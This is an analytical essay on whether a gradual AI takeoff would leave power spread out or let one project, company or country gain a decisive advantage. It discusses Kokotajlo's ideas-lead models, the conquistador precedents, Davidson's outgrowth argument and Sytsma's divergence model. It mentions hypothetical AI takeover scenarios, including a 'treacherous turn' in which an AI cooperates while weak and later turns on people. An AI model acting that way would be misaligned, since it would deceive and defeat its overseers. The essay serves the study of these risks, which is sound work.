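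Hanson thinks innovation seldom depends on one big discovery. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he believes that most of the value in tools comes from the more specific ones, and that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. Academics often reduce their subjects to a few essentials, but organisms and industries progress through many small changes. Hanson holds that human language and culture also came from several modest improvements to the brain. Christiano answers the chimpanzee comparison differently, allowing that a simple change could have had an enormous effect.

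If progress consists of many small parts, no single project can easily make them all. Suppose AI advances through 10,000 equally useful improvements a year, and the leading project makes 200 of them. If it keeps its own improvements secret and everyone else publishes or sells theirs, then after a year it is ahead by 200 improvements, or about a week of the world's progress. If the others cut it off, it loses access to the other 9,800. But if a single discovery is worth as much as all the rest combined, whoever finds it first may be far ahead. So Hanson's argument depends on how evenly value is distributed among innovations and on whether people keep sharing them.

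In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson described what a sudden takeoff would require. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself that was far faster than any earlier method, worked across a very wide range of tasks, and kept working through many orders of magnitude of gain. It would also somehow have to become an agent. These conditions are demanding, although an AI could be dangerous without improving at everything.

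Large language models support only part of Hanson's view. One model can translate a letter, debug a program and analyze a spreadsheet, which is surprising if most of the value lies in specific tools. But several companies in the United States and China have built such models, drawing on chips, data and published research that no single company produced. That looks much more like shared innovation than a discovery by one small team. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now seems less likely, but his argument about sharing doesn't depend on that.

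Christiano thought Hanson's claims about messiness and large numbers of parts were unnecessary and distracted from the stronger part of the case, and he disagreed with many of them. The discovery of a simple, general method for producing intelligence would badly damage Hanson's argument, but it would not refute Christiano's as long as cruder versions of the method came first and were nearly as useful. However, Hanson has a better explanation for why rivals would keep up, which is that they would be using mostly the same parts.

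### Licensed copies and time to catch up

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a takeoff lasting years or decades is more likely to lead to a highly multipolar outcome than one lasting months or less. They reason that a commercial developer would probably license copies of its AI for various uses, and that competitors might have time to catch up.

The second reason depends on how long a slow takeoff lasts. A competitor three years behind has plenty of time to catch up in a takeoff that lasts twenty years. In Christiano's version, which might last only five years, the same competitor would still be near the beginning when the leader was well over halfway through. Licensing works faster, but it leaves licensees dependent on a developer that may be able to withdraw the system or keep a better one for itself.

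Cotton-Barratt and Ord do not think multipolar outcomes are clearly better overall, but they see some advantages. In the short term, such an outcome would probably preserve something close to the existing balance of power, which would leave more time to make AI safe. It would also be less vulnerable to a fault in any one system, or to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough.

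This last advantage is much greater if competitors build their own systems. If a thousand institutions run licensed copies of the same AI, every copy has the same faults, and if that AI is waiting to turn on its users, all of the institutions are at risk. Separately developed systems are less likely to fail together, although developers who use similar methods and data could still make similar mistakes.

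The two authors also expect a slow takeoff to produce far more safety research, whether or not power stays spread. Researchers would know more about the kind of AI they were dealing with, and public support could match or exceed that for work on climate change. They suggest that the total amount of work could increase by a factor of hundreds. However, one reader of Christiano's post argued that a safe AI may have to compete with unsafe systems already in use during a slow takeoff, and that precautions that make it less capable could put it at a disadvantage. In a sudden takeoff, the reader noted, it only has to be capable enough to stop unsafe ones from appearing.

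### Analysts who expect no sharp takeoff

Some analysts of international politics also expect power to stay spread. They think a country benefits from AI mainly by using it throughout its economy and armed forces, and that being first to build the best model doesn't guarantee this. Their reasoning depends little on how similar the best systems are.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, makes this case in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He sees the United States and China competing in four fields: the most advanced models, the chips and data centers that run them, the technology and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one field does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in some fields and neither wins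 outright.

When Kahl wrote in January 2026, American companies controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Yet he thought the best American and Chinese models differed only marginally for many practical purposes, such as summarizing documents or writing routine code. He thought the American decision to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip made a divided outcome more likely, in which American companies keep their lead in advanced services while Chinese companies sell slightly worse but cheaper technology around the world and put AI into more machines and infrastructure.

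The figures support Kahl on ordinary uses, since a sevenfold advantage in computing power had produced only a small difference in results. The advantage could matter much more if AI begins to do most AI research. With similar models and seven times the computing power, American companies could run about seven times as many automated researchers.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five races between the two countries, including races to bring AI into national security organizations and into the economy. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, distinguishes three races in a 2026 paper: to develop the most advanced AI, to spread it through the economy, and to find new applications for it. China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. Chatham House expects that more than two countries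 could develop competitive AI industries, partly because governments no longer want to depend on foreign suppliers and are spending more on defense. It mentions the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine as places where military and dual-use AI is growing.

A fall in AI company valuations could speed this up. Large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and if investors lose patience, attention may shift to cheaper open models that are good enough for most purposes. But the paper also notes that governments might sustain the spending for strategic reasons. Its forecast is openly speculative. It also concerns markets more than power, and a country with a thriving AI industry can still be unable to resist the AI leader in a war.

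The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case that diffusion matters, notably in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but Ding argues that the United States gained more by spreading machine tools through many industries, which it could do because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. If he is right, a country with slightly worse AI but many more people who know how to apply it could gain more than the leader.

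Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom the Lowy Institute quotes, calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage" and not of AI. He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and work out how to get companies and workers to use AI. He thinks China might otherwise do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

Christiano thinks AI could make the economy grow several times faster within a few years, and that rivals will keep up because their AI is nearly as good. These analysts expect slower change because factories, armies and workers take a long time to adopt any AI, so their argument allows for a larger gap between the best models. It would be much weaker if the best AI could speed up adoption by designing the robots and reorganizing the factories, since a lead in models would then soon become a lead in everything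 else. Christiano's argument would be weakened if one country's models became far better than everyone else's, even if its factories took another ten years to use them.

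## The view that a technological lead can be decisive in a gradual takeoff

Christiano has said that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and some people infer from this that no single project will dominate it. In a 2019 essay, which AI Impacts also published, Kokotajlo accepted the comparison but argued against the inference. He estimated a chance of 30 percent or more that one AI project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in such a future. A few months later he realized that a key step in his argument was wrong.

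He did not expect a human group to take over the world, but he thought an AI might if its developers had failed to align its goals. Developers who succeeded in aligning their AI might choose not to take over, and instead use their advantage for something like helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo started by imagining wars between countries from different decades. He compared their strength using the Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than both Poland and the entire world of 1910. More generally, he claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier.

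His best evidence comes from naval and air combat. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. He called a fleet obsolete if one ship of the new type could defeat all of it. He thought that planes in a dogfight against planes 30 years older would be limited only by how much ammunition they carried.

Thirty years of progress would take three years if progress became ten times as fast, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, if it became a hundred times as fast. Kokotajlo concluded that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Leads of that length seemed fairly common in technology, so one might well exist in AI.

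One reader of the essay doubted the historical claim, arguing that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the industry and trade that supplied them did not exist yet. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before the fuel ran out and used what it found there. The reader also pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons roughly 30 years ahead of its opponents' and still suffered a political defeat. The Americans were not fighting with everything they had, so the case is weak evidence about who would win an all-out war. But it does illustrate that world domination requires holding territory as well as winning battles.

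Another reader noticed that the historical examples are countries, while the projects in the argument are mostly companies. An aircraft manufacturer sent 30 years back in time might not be able to build much, because it would depend on materials and parts that other companies had not yet invented. The reader did not think this was a serious problem for AI, because hardware progress seemed to be slowing while software progress sped up, so faster progress would probably depend more on software. But someone would still have to manufacture any weapons the AI designed.

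### How a leader could keep its discoveries secret

Nobody gained a 30-year lead over all rivals during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its secrets more easily, because it would have far fewer people to watch than a national economy and would need secrecy for a few years at most.

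In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration. They keep using everyone else's published research but stop sharing their own. Their discoveries could still get out through spies and leaks, or because the companies have to sell products that others can copy. Kokotajlo expected progress to speed up much more than either of these ways for discoveries to spread.

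Leaks depend on people, companies and governments, which Kokotajlo thought would work much as they do now. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a secretive project for about five years. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company was covering losses of something like a billion dollars a year. When Christiano objected that a secretive project would fall behind in a booming economy, Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax the boom and give the revenue to the project. This is a good answer for a state project, but it does not help a company acting alone.

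Some advantages might even lengthen the lead. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment more easily, and a product with more users can yield more data for improving it. A large company can also lobby for regulations that keep competitors out.

Kokotajlo imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months midway through the takeoff because of leaks, spying and sales. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But a speedup of 10 to 100 times makes six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. For six months to equal 30 years, progress has to be at least 60 times as fast, so the scenario requires a speedup in the upper part of Christiano's range.

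### Ideas and clock time

The more serious mistake was assuming that a lead of several years at the start would probably last through the takeoff. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo explained that he had confused two measures of a lead. An ideas lead is the number of discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how many months or years the follower needs to reach the leader's present position.

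Suppose projects normally gain 30 ideas a year. A leader that has hoarded 90 ideas is then three years ahead. If every project starts gaining 300 ideas a year, those 90 ideas put the leader only 0.3 years ahead, even if none of them leak. It would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to hoard or publish them. Everyone can use the published ideas, and a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. How the lead changes depends on how much the projects publish.

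If every project hoards all its ideas, the clock-time lead stays the same. Say the leader has 800 ideas, the follower has 100, and both totals double every year. The follower needs three years to reach 800. After one year the totals are 1,600 and 200, so the lead in ideas has grown from 700 to 1,400, but the follower is still three years behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first.

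Suppose that 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries. In the comparison with cars, these discoveries are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

Suppose a leader has 90 secret ideas and gains 30 more a year, of which 27 are public and three it keeps secret. Suppose also, in the leader's favor, that the follower discovers nothing and relies entirely on public ideas. At 27 a year, the follower would need three years and four months to make up the 90. If the pace then rises steadily to ten times its starting level over four years, the leader gains about 470 ideas, 47 of them secret, so its lead grows from 90 ideas to 137. But the follower now receives 270 public ideas a year and can make up 137 in about six months.

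Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century, if the leader makes only a small part of the general progress. He withdrew his original argument but still believed that a 30-year lead had once been enough to be decisive and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were common.

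### Does power depend on ideas or on time?

A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the ideas lead rather than the clock-time lead. If so, the leader in the example has become slightly stronger relative to the follower, and the lead's fall from years to months is misleading. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

His rule for a decisive lead already amounts to counting ideas. If the Industrial Revolution produced 30 ideas a year, a 30-year lead was worth 900 ideas. Three years at 300 ideas a year also comes to 900, and so does 0.3 years at 3,000. A lead that shrinks in clock time can therefore still be decisive, because the lead required shrinks too. But the leader starts 90 ideas ahead and must get 900 ahead, and in the example it gets only 137 ahead.

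Nobody knows whether a fixed number of ideas is what matters. Kokotajlo said it would be strong confirmation if the number of years needed for domination had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but he had no such data. Counting ideas also ignores differences in their value. Another commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. A leader with 137 secrets could be far more dangerous if most of them concern breaking into computers than if they are spread across every field.

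### Could one company do enough of the research?

In his review, Kokotajlo allowed for one way a single company could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought research might be so unevenly distributed that 30 percent of the strategically relevant progress happened inside one company. If this were so at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he wrote, it would probably be enough.

The same example provides a test of this. As before, the leader starts 90 ideas ahead and leaks nothing for four years, and the follower makes no discoveries of its own. By Kokotajlo's rule, a decisive lead is about 900 ideas.

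| Leader's share of discoveries | Rise in pace over four years | Ideas lead at the end | Clock-time lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 times | 137 | 6 months |
| 10 percent | 100 times | 348 | 7 weeks |
| 30 percent | 10 times | 231 | 13 months |
| 30 percent | 100 times | 864 | 5 months |

With a tenfold rise, a 30 percent share falls far short of the threshold. Even a leader that made every discovery itself would be only 559 ideas ahead after four years, because there would be too few discoveries in total. With a hundredfold rise, a 30 percent share comes very close to the threshold. So Kokotajlo's guess is reasonable at the fast end of Christiano's range and doubtful at the slow end.

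The example favors the leader by assuming an idle follower and perfect secrecy, but it also keeps the leader's share of research fixed, which could understate its advantage. In Kokotajlo's model, a project with more ideas also discovers more, so a company that began with 30 percent of the research might do half of it a few years later. He specified 30 percent as the starting share, so it could grow. But the share would be more likely to fall if the leader's success attracted investment to competitors, as usually happens when an industry grows quickly.

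### What if leaks do not speed up?

The correction left in place the claim that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research. A commenter on the review made a version of this claim. Spying depends largely on social arrangements, such as who trusts whom and who works where, and AI might change these much more slowly than it changes technology. A project that stayed equally good at keeping secrets could then hoard more and more ideas as research sped up.

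Suppose a leader makes 10 percent of all discoveries and each one leaks after two years. If there are 30 discoveries a year in total, the leader makes three of them and has six secrets at any time. At 300 a year it has 60 secrets, and at 3,000 it has 600, two thirds of the way to Kokotajlo's threshold. If leaks sped up in proportion to research, the leader would never have more than six. The two-year delay only keeps the lead constant at under three months of clock time, but a constant lead is worth more as progress accelerates.

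Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor and said that something like it had been behind his original argument. He was unsure whether it would be strong enough to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead, but he was comfortable predicting that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

A follower that steals technology must also learn to use it. One reader of the 2019 essay observed that countries in the industrial era had decades to do this, and that a few months might be too short for a follower to use the leader's code as skillfully as the leader does. Another replied that AI would probably speed up this learning too, since software can do much of the testing and tuning. AI may also help both spies and the people trying to catch them. Kokotajlo was not confident about the balance and wanted somebody to study it in depth.

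Kokotajlo and a commenter disagreed about how much of his 2019 essay survived the correction. The commenter thought the correction changed the argument only slightly. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff *can* still produce a decisive advantage, but thought his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely research is distributed, the more strongly general progress erodes any one project's lead. Kokotajlo's assessment seems better, since the essay had estimated a chance of 30 percent or more, which is much more than a bare possibility.

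### Small groups that conquered large empires

Another gap in the argument was that the 30-year figure comes from comparing great powers with the rest of the world, whereas a billion-dollar AI project, as a reader pointed out, makes up only about 1/100,000 of the world economy.

Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of how close anyone is to taking over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with, by Kokotajlo's rough guess, less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, and was ruling it about three years later. If leads that small can be enough, a leader might need far fewer than 900 ideas.

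Kokotajlo probably got the comparison with the Spanish conquests from a reader in Katja Grace's 2014 discussion, and he developed it at length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Cortés arrived in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000, he took the emperor hostage and governed through him. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army.

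An uprising then drove the Spaniards out of the city with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and organized a general revolt. By the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He gained access to the emperor by promising to come in peace, then ambushed his retinue, took him hostage and gave orders through him. After having the emperor killed, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through puppets, though rebellions continued for decades.

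Kokotajlo argued that the invaders had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better. Their handguns took a long time to reload, and some of the invaders exchanged their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He thought they also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of such encounters. Pizarro interviewed Cortés beforehand, whereas the Incas didn't know what had happened to the Aztecs.

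Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror does not have to defeat all rivals at once, because each victory brings new allies, who may include the defeated enemy, and they help win the next battle. In Grace's discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI advising one side in a human war might therefore need to be only somewhat better than the other AIs around it. For the same reason, he imagined a company gaining control of its government instead of fighting it.

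### Disease and allies

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the 2020 essay, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed the emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war. By one account it killed 60 to 90 percent of the population within a few years. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. Barnett attributed the delay to Africans' resistance to Old World diseases. He suggested that anyone drawing lessons for AI should worry about engineered pandemics.

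Kokotajlo answered that even if an epidemic had killed 90 percent of an empire 10,000 times the size of the invading force, that force would still have conquered an empire 1,000 times its size. Barnett replied that losing nine people out of ten makes a society more than ten times weaker, because its chain of command collapses, the survivors are sick or disabled, and nobody tends the crops. Kokotajlo thought that the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to 50 percent, and that Europe's governments had survived the Black Death without falling to small bands of adventurers. He admitted that he had not studied the comparison.

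His third case involved no epidemic or civil war. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, against enemies who sometimes had more cannons. Barnett answered that Afonso mostly took trading ports and that history is full of successful campaigns. Taking ports certainly fell far short of dominating India or the Ottoman Empire.

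Kokotajlo then tested his views by reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history. He published his predictions in advance in *predictions questions about conquistadors* and later scored them. He had predicted, with 80 percent confidence, that he would give Cortés more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox. After reading the history, he thought the chance was definitely above 10 percent and possibly above 50, because Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and because smallpox killed his allies too. He had expected steel armor to matter most among the Spanish technologies, but ended up ranking horses first. He also found that a small fleet built on the lake around Tenochtitlán had been extremely important and perhaps necessary.

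These results weaken the claim that disease explains everything, at least for Mexico. But Kokotajlo judged his own vague predictions, mainly from one old book, and a commenter recommended several modern historians who give a different account. They say Cortés and Pizarro relied on local allies to bring down fairly new and very unpopular empires, and were far from fully controlling the territory for a long time. Local peoples had also been looking for allies against one another. After the conquest, the Spaniards left most local power structures in place and worked through existing elites.

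Kokotajlo himself estimated that local allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. It is therefore misleading to treat the conquest as a victory of 500 men over millions, and the case gives little support to the idea that a modest technological lead multiplies an army's strength ten thousand times. It does support his narrower claim that a small group can end up in charge of a large coalition. He also argued that the slow consolidation of the conquest did not matter much for his purposes, because people who have lost any realistic chance of expelling an invader have been conquered in the sense relevant to AI, even if the worst consequences come much later.

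The comparison still favors a small AI project less than it seems to. Cortés and Pizarro could claim to represent a powerful king, which may have helped them get their first audiences, and neither empire could strike back at Spain. An AI company operates within reach of a government that can tax it, search its offices or cut off its electricity. The invaders were also less successful against the Maya, who were already divided into smaller groups and had no single emperor to take hostage. Divisions among AI powers would give a would-be conqueror more potential allies, but also more separate rivals to overcome.

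## The view that economic growth alone can make a lead decisive

A country that kept growing faster than everyone else could come to dominate the world without conquering anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. His best guess is that the country leading in AI probably could outgrow all the others combined, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force.

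### Why a larger economy might pull away

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both double every 30 years, it will still be about eight times as large a century from now. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. He thinks the growth rate would keep rising, though he notes that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

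He illustrates the consequence with a curve on which bigger economies grow faster:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Suppose an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, and k is 0.01. Two economies that neither trade nor copy each other have starting sizes (Y0) of 2 and 1, so they initially grow at 2 and 1 percent a year. After 40 years their sizes are 10 and 1.67, and their ratio has risen from 2 to 6. After 49 years their sizes are 100 and 1.96, and the ratio is 51.

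In year 50 the larger economy becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but the argument doesn't depend on that last year. The smaller economy follows the same path and stays 50 years behind, but as growth accelerates, more of it fits into those 50 years. In a milder example, Davidson supposes that the leader is 50 percent larger than its rival, which at 3 percent growth puts it 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, those 14 years include seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. Kokotajlo's comparison with two cars on a highway works the same way, with output in place of ideas.

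### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

Because countries trade, Davidson thinks trading blocs matter more than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. He concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He doubts that the United States could bargain its way up from a quarter, because it would lose the most if trade stopped, so its threat to stop trading would carry little weight.

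He thinks AI itself might raise the leader's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 percent of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds.

Britain is a weak precedent for this. Its rise took four centuries, started from a tiny base and stopped far short of half of world output, and its industrial lead then eroded despite its efforts to protect it. The example shows that a technological leader's share can grow a great deal, but also that the argument does not rest on growth alone, since the leader needs something other than size to get from a quarter of world output to half.

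A bloc could pass the threshold more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. Without Australia, they would fall below half. At 3 percent growth, a bloc with 50.5 percent of output would also start only eight months ahead of the rest. To fit seven doublings into eight months, output would have to double every five weeks. A country with 73 percent would be 33 years ahead, so doubling every four or five years would be enough. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible near the limits of technology, but the bloc would have to hold together until then.

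### Can a leader do without the rest of the world?

No country makes everything it needs. For example, chip factories in other countries depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterward, and if its economy doubled every year, it could recover in about 19 months. It might avoid the loss by negotiating a deal that let its share keep rising, or it might gradually reduce its dependence on other countries.

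This answer assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses only half of its own. The two sides then produce the same amount. The assumption could also understate the leader's advantage, because a leader with the best AI might rebuild missing industries faster than anyone else. The threshold is therefore not simply 50 percent when countries need different things from one another.

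### Would the technology spread?

Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. A government could try to guard its discoveries, but its companies would want to sell them.

Suppose an American company sells an AI service to a German manufacturer. Both companies gain, and other Germans learn something about how to make such technology themselves. This reduces the American share of future output, but the American company does not bear that loss, so it has no reason to refuse the sale. To protect that share, the US government would have to forbid the sale or charge the company for the lost advantage, and do the same for many other sales.

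Companies would be under strong pressure to sell abroad because AI's mental work is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. An American company with a monopoly on the best AI might take most of the profit, but if several companies competed, the German manufacturers might take most of it. In either case, engineers in Germany could take the robots apart.

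A country might still try to stop all this. A small group that seized power in the leading country could use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, and could block every trade that helped rivals catch up. Davidson thinks it more likely that a coalition of the United States and its allies would extend the existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same.

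### Who would be excluded next?

If a bloc outgrew everyone else, it would set a precedent that a majority of its members could later follow to outgrow the rest of the bloc. Members who foresee this may prefer not to try. Bostrom thought human conspirators would hold back for the same reason.

Davidson has several answers. The members may take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They may find a way to use AI to make binding promises. If they share an ideology such as liberalism, a smaller group within the bloc may have nothing comparable to unite it. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop half its economy from breaking away. He finds the last two the most convincing.

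The last answer seems right, but it does not help an alliance. The United States accounts for 25 of the 50.5 percentage points held by the bloc described above. Once the rest of the world had become irrelevant, it would have 49.5 percent of the remaining output and would need only one small ally to outgrow the others. The Europeans and the Japanese could foresee this, which would give them a good reason to keep trading with outsiders.

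A leader might also try to make its position permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country far ahead in technology could claim much of the rest. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system or only 60 percent. Even a proportional share would matter. A country that reached 90 percent of world output through better technology would normally lose its lead as technology approached its limits and others caught up, but it would keep the resources it had already claimed.

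### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo thought the leader would need much less effort. He repeated his 2019 argument that when research speeds up, leaks and copying speed up much less. If a country's technology advanced at 100 times the normal speed, its products would be obsolete before rivals had learned to make them. He concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start in AI self-improvement (years would certainly be enough, and months might be) and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

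Davidson did not see why copying would speed up less than inventing, since someone who copies starts with more clues. The two had different rivals in mind. Kokotajlo was imagining human engineers, while Davidson was imagining engineers with powerful AI, either their own or rented from the leader. Kokotajlo agreed that countries with equally good AI might copy almost 100 times as fast. Davidson agreed that countries whose AI was six months behind during a very fast takeoff might well be too slow.

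They still disagreed about what happens next. Davidson expected software to stop improving at some point, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories took many more years to multiply, the followers could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo expected robots and factories to multiply while software was still improving, so the leader would already have more than half of the useful machinery when the followers' AI caught up.

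They also disagreed about companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work on secrets kept in people's heads and on offline machines, and he thought that going to the suppliers would take many months. He worried more that the leader might sabotage other AI projects, which would leave ASML with no other company to deal with.

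Kokotajlo's case is strong if the followers have nothing comparable to the leader's AI. It is much weaker in a gradual takeoff, because many countries are already using slightly worse AI, including to copy the leader.

### One company against the world

In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether a single company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up. The world has roughly $400 trillion of such capital, so the company could not buy that much. Suppose it somehow acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months left. If the machinery can double itself every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion. If the machinery doubles once a year, as Davidson expects soon after AI can do all human work, the company ends up with $1.7 trillion.

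He later decided to count the time from the end of the rapid improvement in software, when the company would have better AI and might build robots much faster. This made the scenario seem more plausible to him, but he still thought it unlikely. A company could refuse trades that help its rivals more easily than a country could, but it would be building up industrial power on the territory of a government with strong reasons to intervene.

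### A model of when leads grow

Davidson was unsure whether growth would outrun diffusion. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research institute RAND, tried to work out the conditions under which it would. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower cannot restore the balance. The definition depends on the direction in which the gap is moving, so the gap need not be large yet. A leader with this advantage also can't necessarily force the follower to do anything.

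His model has one leader and one follower, which can be countries or blocs. It tracks three gaps between them: x in the quality of technology, z in how much work AI does in the economy, and h in hardware such as chips, data centers and energy supply. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's. A gap of 0 therefore means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. The gaps change as follows:

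dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income per person. The terms φ, ξ and ψ stand for a head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after a few months or years. The other parameters describe how the economies behave without that head start.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: it shrinks if λx is negative, because knowledge spreads, and grows if λx is positive, because better AI speeds up further progress | −0.30 to 0.50 |
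| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

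A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. The term min(z, h) appears because developers learn only from AI that runs, so a leader learns nothing from AI it wants to deploy but lacks the hardware to support.

The income gap depends on how quickly investors respond. If they respond at once and hardware is plentiful, y is x + z. If they respond slowly, 70 percent of x + z appears immediately, and the rest arrives as the leader accumulates more buildings and machinery. Sytsma shows that with plentiful hardware, slow investment delays the widening of the gap but cannot stop it.

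### Divergence without self-improving AI

The model allows a lead to grow even if technology spreads to the follower. Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and λx and λz are both negative. The first two equations become

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

Write |λx| for the size of λx without its minus sign. The technology gap widens only if β·z is greater than |λx|·x, which means that z must be more than |λx|/β times x. The deployment gap widens only if ρ·x is greater than |λz|·z, which means that z must be less than ρ/|λz| times x. Both gaps can widen together only if the first limit is below the second, and that happens when

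β·ρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the gaps. If the left side is larger, even a small lead eventually grows.

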